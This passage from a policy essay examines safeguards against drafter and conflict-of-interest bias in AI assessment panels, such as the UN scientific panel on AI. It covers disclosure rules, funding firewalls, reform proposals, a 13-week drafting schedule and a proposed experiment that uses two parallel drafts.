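Signed minority statements are a safeguard at the other end of the process. The Institute of Medicine requires an explanation of any differences of opinion about a recommendation, and the ozone treaty's technology groups printed minority views when they couldn't agree. These statements take little effort to produce, and governments can learn from them what the dispute is about. But a junior researcher may not want to sign one against a famous chair. Anonymous estimates help with this problem. A determined member could also attach objections to every page, though a limit of 150 words and a requirement to cite evidence would help prevent that.

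### Declaring interests

Tucker and colleagues compare how three international bodies handle their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual disclosure forms in a searchable database. The WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors fill in confidential forms, which a standing committee reviews.

The European system lets a journalist notice a conflict of interest that officials missed. The IPCC system may encourage franker answers, but outsiders have to trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European approach for the UN panel, which seems right for a field where many experts have worked for or taken money from AI companies.

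Disclosure should cover everyone who can change the text. The IPCC's policy covers both its authors and the professional staff of its support units. The UN panel could extend its own rule to its rapporteurs and drafting staff.

Published conflict-of-interest forms are only as reliable as the answers people give. At Britain's guideline agency, NICE, developers have to take the information "on trust", according to *Managing conflicts of interest in the UK National Institute for Health*. Many organisations also overlook intellectual interests, such as a panel member's attachment to a theory or to their own study. Relias Media's *Conflicts of Interest Are Prevalent in Clinical Guidelines* describes a study of cardiology and lung guidelines that found such conflicts were common, but nobody had stepped aside because of one.

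Barring people from voting can fail too. *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy* (Neumann, Akl and colleagues, 2013) examined the anonymous votes the chest physicians held when they met to settle their last disputes. The rules barred members with conflicts of interest from voting. All 14 such members complied in one dispute, but in seven others compliance ranged from one member in 19 to one in three. If the ineligible members had all voted with the majority, their votes may have changed two recommendations.

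Only nine of the guidelines' 628 recommendations went to a vote. For the rest, who drafted the text and who spoke up mattered more than who could vote. Giving ballots only to eligible members would keep the vote secret and the rule enforceable, but an AI panel that rarely votes would do better to stop members from drafting passages that judge their own studies.

The Institute of Medicine also says that the chair should have no conflicts of interest, including intellectual ones. Taken literally, that would rule out Yoshua Bengio and almost anyone else eminent enough to lead an AI assessment. It would be more practical for chairs to let someone else make the final decision on passages about their own research or proposals.

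### Money and reporting lines

Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report. They also want a "firewall" between the UN panel's scientific work and its secretariat. The UN panel has taken a small step toward this by having its drafting staff answer to the panel on content. The International AI Safety Report would need a bigger change, because its staff work mostly for the British institute that hosts it.

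The spinal surgery project shows how a firewall can work. Medtronic provided $2.5 million without conditions, according to the trade publication RYOrtho. The two teams sent their questions to a coordinator at the Yale project and never dealt with the company directly. A Medtronic representative could comment on the drafts, but the Oregon team still concluded that Medtronic's product had almost no clinical benefit and might raise the risk of cancer.

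One case can't show that such arrangements usually work, and no study seems to have compared assessments with pooled and earmarked funding. Pooling can also reduce funding, because a government may decide not to pay for a particular meeting if it gets no credit for it. An assessment with no money depends even more on whichever members and staff have time to spare.

### How strong the evidence is

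| Safeguard | Step it protects | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence team | Choosing studies | Some: one set of guidelines became more cautious, but several rules changed at once |
| Written rules for evidence | Choosing and describing studies | Fairly good for better methods, weak for better conclusions |
| Committee that can block a text | Outline and final draft | Fairly good for better methods at the WHO, but with no proper comparison group |
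| Published drafts, comments and replies | Review and revision | Some: outsiders can trace mistakes afterwards |
| Rotating or paired drafters | First draft | Very little |
| Private estimates before the draft | First draft and stated confidence | Indirect, from anchoring experiments |
| Signed minority statements | Final wording | A few examples |
| Public declarations of interest | Choosing people | Weak, because they rely on honest answers |
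| Barring conflicted members from votes | Final wording | Poor where members police themselves in secret votes |
| Pooled funding and separate reporting lines | Every step | One encouraging case |

None of the studies behind this table measured whether a panel's conclusions became more accurate. The cheap safeguards are still worth adopting because they do little harm if they fail. An expensive one, such as a separate evidence team for every chapter, needs stronger justification.

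### What reformers have proposed for AI

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the UN produce a broad report on AI with governments closely involved, while independent scientists continue a narrower one on advanced AI. That is roughly what has happened. Readers could check each report against the other, but this safeguard is weaker when the same person leads both.

While governments were still negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a more detailed design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report. Four working groups would report every six months and publish preliminary drafts. A council of 40 governments would then approve the annual report.

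Any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 took part. This would prevent a single government from blocking text, as can happen at the IPCC. But it would also let 27 governments overrule the experts on a scientific finding, so a safer version would allow only the footnotes.

The experts themselves would have no right to a footnote. Instead, Morse and colleagues want the report to include "all credible positions". This is a good principle, but the drafters would decide which positions are credible. The proposal deliberately gives governments a say, to combine scientific independence with political legitimacy. For example, Britain's AI institute would help lead the working group on risk on behalf of the network of national AI safety institutes.

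In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that neither the International AI Safety Report nor the AI summits create agreement among scientists. The Safety Report summarises evidence, including any existing agreement. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, could try to build agreement through a permanent working group, a special category of papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

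The surveys are the proposal's most useful check on drafters. If thousands of researchers had already answered a question, readers could compare a panel's wording with the spread of opinion in the field. Two objections are that policy isn't the conference's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani's reply, that the surveys could start with technical questions such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy, seems sensible.

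NeurIPS's heavy dependence on industry money is a harder problem. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage it much as it handles conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. The chest physicians' experience suggests it would have to enforce the rules, not just announce them.

Tucker and colleagues address the UN panel as it now exists. Besides the changes to funding and disclosure, they ask for published meeting summaries, published responses to experts' comments, and a standing conflict-of-interest committee that can make members step aside. The panel could publish the summaries and responses on its own, but governments and UN officials would have to change the funding and the secretariat's position. The summaries would help outsiders, though staff would have to draft them too.

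Too many checks could also stall the drafting. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a meeting of diplomats, UN officials and experts where one lesson drawn from other scientific panels was that they need "a small and empowered core writing team". Participants also called for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making. These aims are compatible, since a small team can have a lot of freedom to write and still be required to explain its drafting decisions.

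### Fitting the checks into three months

The main objection to these safeguards is that they take time. The two spinal surgery teams took about eight months to produce drafts and another ten to publish. An AI assessment that took 18 months would describe models that few people still used, and a late warning can do more harm than a slightly slanted one. This is a good argument against copying medicine's safeguards in full, but a much weaker one against the quicker checks, most of which can run alongside necessary work.

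Here is one possible schedule for a 13-week report by a panel of 40.

| Week | Main work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Panel agrees the questions | Publish the interests of members, writers and staff; fix the rules for choosing evidence |
| 2–3 | A small team collects and rates studies | Members record private estimates at the end of week 3 |
| 4–6 | Drafters write | Two teams separately draft the most disputed section |
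| 7 | Panel discusses the draft | Compare the text with the private estimates; combine the two versions of the disputed section |
| 8–9 | Outside experts review | Publish the draft; each reviewer marks up to three comments as serious |
| 10–11 | Drafters revise | Answer every serious comment in writing; review editors check the answers |
| 12 | Panel settles the text | Review editors release or hold each section; members repeat their estimates and submit minority statements |
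| 13 | Staff prepare the release | Someone who didn't write the summary checks its figures against the original sources; publish comments and tracked changes |

Outside review takes the most time, four of the 13 weeks including revisions. The limit on serious comments keeps the work manageable. If 60 reviewers each mark three comments as serious, the drafters have 180 to answer. At 20 minutes each, that is 60 hours of work, or ten hours for each of six drafters. They can read the remaining comments and make any needed fixes without replying to each one.

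The power to hold a section needn't delay the rest of the report, because the panel could publish on time with a note explaining why one section will follow later. If a company releases a major new model in week 12, the chair can add a signed and dated note, as Bengio did in January 2025, rather than reopen the chapters.

The schedule leaves no time for a full systematic review of every question or a second round of outside comments, and the organisers would have to settle the funding and reporting lines before week 1. For an urgent brief written in two or three weeks, outside review would shrink to a few days. The panel could still declare interests, record estimates, publish dissents and have someone check the main figures. Checking the figures might take an afternoon, and it would probably have caught the 77% claim in the International AI Safety Report.

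### Testing drafters directly

The schedule includes two drafts of one section because that would be a useful check, but with a little more work it could also measure drafter influence. The spinal surgery project shows that two careful teams can reach different conclusions. It doesn't show whether a panel would have corrected them, because each team published its own report. An AI panel could find out as follows:

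1. The panel chooses a section, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and lists 20 questions that it must answer.
2. Two teams get the same studies, page limit and deadline, and write separate drafts without contact.
3. The organisers divide the 40 members at random into two groups of 20. Each group revises one of the drafts until its members would sign it.
4. Outside readers, who don't know which team wrote which draft, compare the answers before and after revision.
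5. The whole panel then sees both revised versions and writes the one it will publish.

Suppose the original drafts give different answers to ten of the 20 questions, and the revised versions still differ on six. Two groups of experts would disagree on some points even if they had started from the same text, so the drafters may not be responsible for all six differences. To estimate the drafters' share, the organisers should also give both groups an identical draft of another section. If the groups differ on two of 20 questions there, the drafters probably account for about four of the six differences in the first section.

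The last step tests the safeguard by showing the full panel both drafts of each disputed section. If the panel quickly settles the differences, the drafters' influence came largely from the lack of an alternative, and writing two drafts is worth the money. If the panel still can't agree, the experts are divided, and the report should state this.

One trial wouldn't settle much because twenty members is a small group, an unusually persuasive person could sway it, and drafters who know they are in an experiment may take more care than usual. The panel would need to repeat the test over several reports, with different subjects and writers. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a field when the aim is agreement, but here both drafts feed into one published text.

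Testing this on a short section might take two or three extra writers three weeks, plus some of the members' time. The result would be valuable even if the two groups turned very different drafts into nearly the same text, because critics could then worry less about who writes the text and more about who picks the panel.
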